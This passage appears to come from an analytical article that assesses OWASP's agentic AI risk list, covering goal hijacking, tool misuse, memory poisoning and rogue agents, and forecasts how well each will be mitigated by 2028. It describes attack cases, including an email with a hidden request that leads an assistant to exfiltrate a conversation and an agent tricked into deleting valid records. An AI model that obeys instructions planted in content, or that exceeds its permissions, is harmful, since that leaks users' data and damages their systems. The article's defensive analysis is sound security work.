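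The main obstacle is that a missing permission causes an error at once, while an unnecessary one causes no trouble until somebody abuses it, so a developer in a hurry will tend to grant too much. The default also works only if the connected service offers narrow permissions. If a calendar service offers only full access, the agent's developer can't request access to today's meetings alone.

**Goal hijacking (ASI01).** In a variant of EchoLeak from the same slides, a user asks an assistant to summarise an email thread. One message contains a hidden request for the full conversation and earlier attachments, and the assistant sends them to the attacker. According to the newsletter Resilient Cyber, OWASP's advice includes treating all natural-language input as untrusted, limiting privileges, and checking what the user intended before important actions.

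A tool can find problems by testing the assistant with a thousand hostile emails, but even if all of them fail, the next one might work. Checking intent is hard to turn into a pass-or-fail item because somebody would have to define what the user intended.

A framework could permanently withdraw every tool an attacker could use to send data by the time the agent first reads something untrusted. Dongol proved, with a computer checking the proof, that this stops injected instructions from leaking additional data under certain assumptions. This suits an assistant that only summarises email, but one that replies to email must be able to send after reading. The proof also requires a plan fixed in advance, so it doesn't cover agents whose model chooses each step as it goes. No known fix for those agents preserves everything they can do.

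The other eight risks fall between these two or close to one of them.

| Risk | Can a tool check it? | Can a framework make it the default? | Does a known fix exist? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool misuse (ASI02) | Partly: it can find deletion tools that need no approval | Partly: approval before deletions and payments | Partly: limits reduce the damage |
| Supply chain (ASI04) | Yes: missing signatures, changed versions | Yes: fixed versions, signed components | Yes for silent changes; no for a component that was malicious from the start |
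| Unexpected code execution (ASI05) | Yes: tests that try to leave the sandbox | Yes: sandbox on | Yes, for containing the damage |
| Memory poisoning (ASI06) | Partly: whether users' memories are separate | Partly: separation, labels for sources | No: planted text can look like an ordinary fact |
| Inter-agent communication (ASI07) | Yes: unsigned messages | Yes: signatures, identity checks | Yes for forgery; no for hostile text from a genuine agent |
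| Cascading failures (ASI08) | Partly: whether limits exist | Partly: limits on the rate of actions | Partly: the right limit depends on the business |
| Human trust (ASI09) | No | Partly: approval screens that show the actual action | No |
| Rogue agents (ASI10) | Partly: tests find some misbehaviour | Partly: logs, emergency stop | No |

Tool misuse and cascading failures need the most judgement from the developer. In one of Sotiropoulos's examples, an attacker persuades an agent that valid records are "old", and the agent deletes them with a tool it is allowed to use. In another, a security agent mistakes ordinary traffic for an attack, so other agents shut down parts of the network. A framework can limit how many records an agent may delete or machines it may disconnect, but only the company knows what limits are safe.

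### Forecasts to the end of 2028

The forecasts run to three years after OWASP published the agentic list. The percentages are rough judgements, not the result of a calculation.

| Risks | Forecast | Confidence | What would prove it wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excess privileges, supply chain, code execution, forged messages between agents | Protection becomes clearly more common, mostly where a supplier turns it on | 75% | No clear rise, or an equal rise among agents whose suppliers leave the protection off |
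| Tool misuse, cascading failures | Most new agents have approval steps or limits, but many settings still allow serious damage | 65% | Testers examine a random sample of agents and find that fewer than one in ten can do serious damage without approval |
| Goal hijacking, memory poisoning, human trust, rogue agents | The list alone produces no measurable improvement | 80% | Developers who received the list at random build agents that resist attacks clearly better than those of a control group using the same models |
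| Goal hijacking of agents that read strangers' text and choose their own steps | Persistent attackers still succeed against some leading products | 70% | Independent teams attack the leading products for months, adapt their methods and never succeed |

The forecast for excess privileges and similar risks is fairly optimistic because the protections are familiar, tools can check them, and buyers can ask for them. The forecast could be wrong if suppliers decide that strict defaults drive away too many customers. For tool misuse and cascading failures, the precedent is broken access control, which is still first in the OWASP Top 10. A framework can't settle any of these problems by itself because the right limits depend on the business.

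Of the forecasts, the one that persistent attackers will still succeed is the most likely to be overturned by progress in AI. Gray Swan's attack success rate fell by almost two-thirds between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, and stronger models also reduce the drawbacks of the protective designs. If both trends continue, hijacking could become rare in well-built products before 2028, mostly because of the model suppliers' work.
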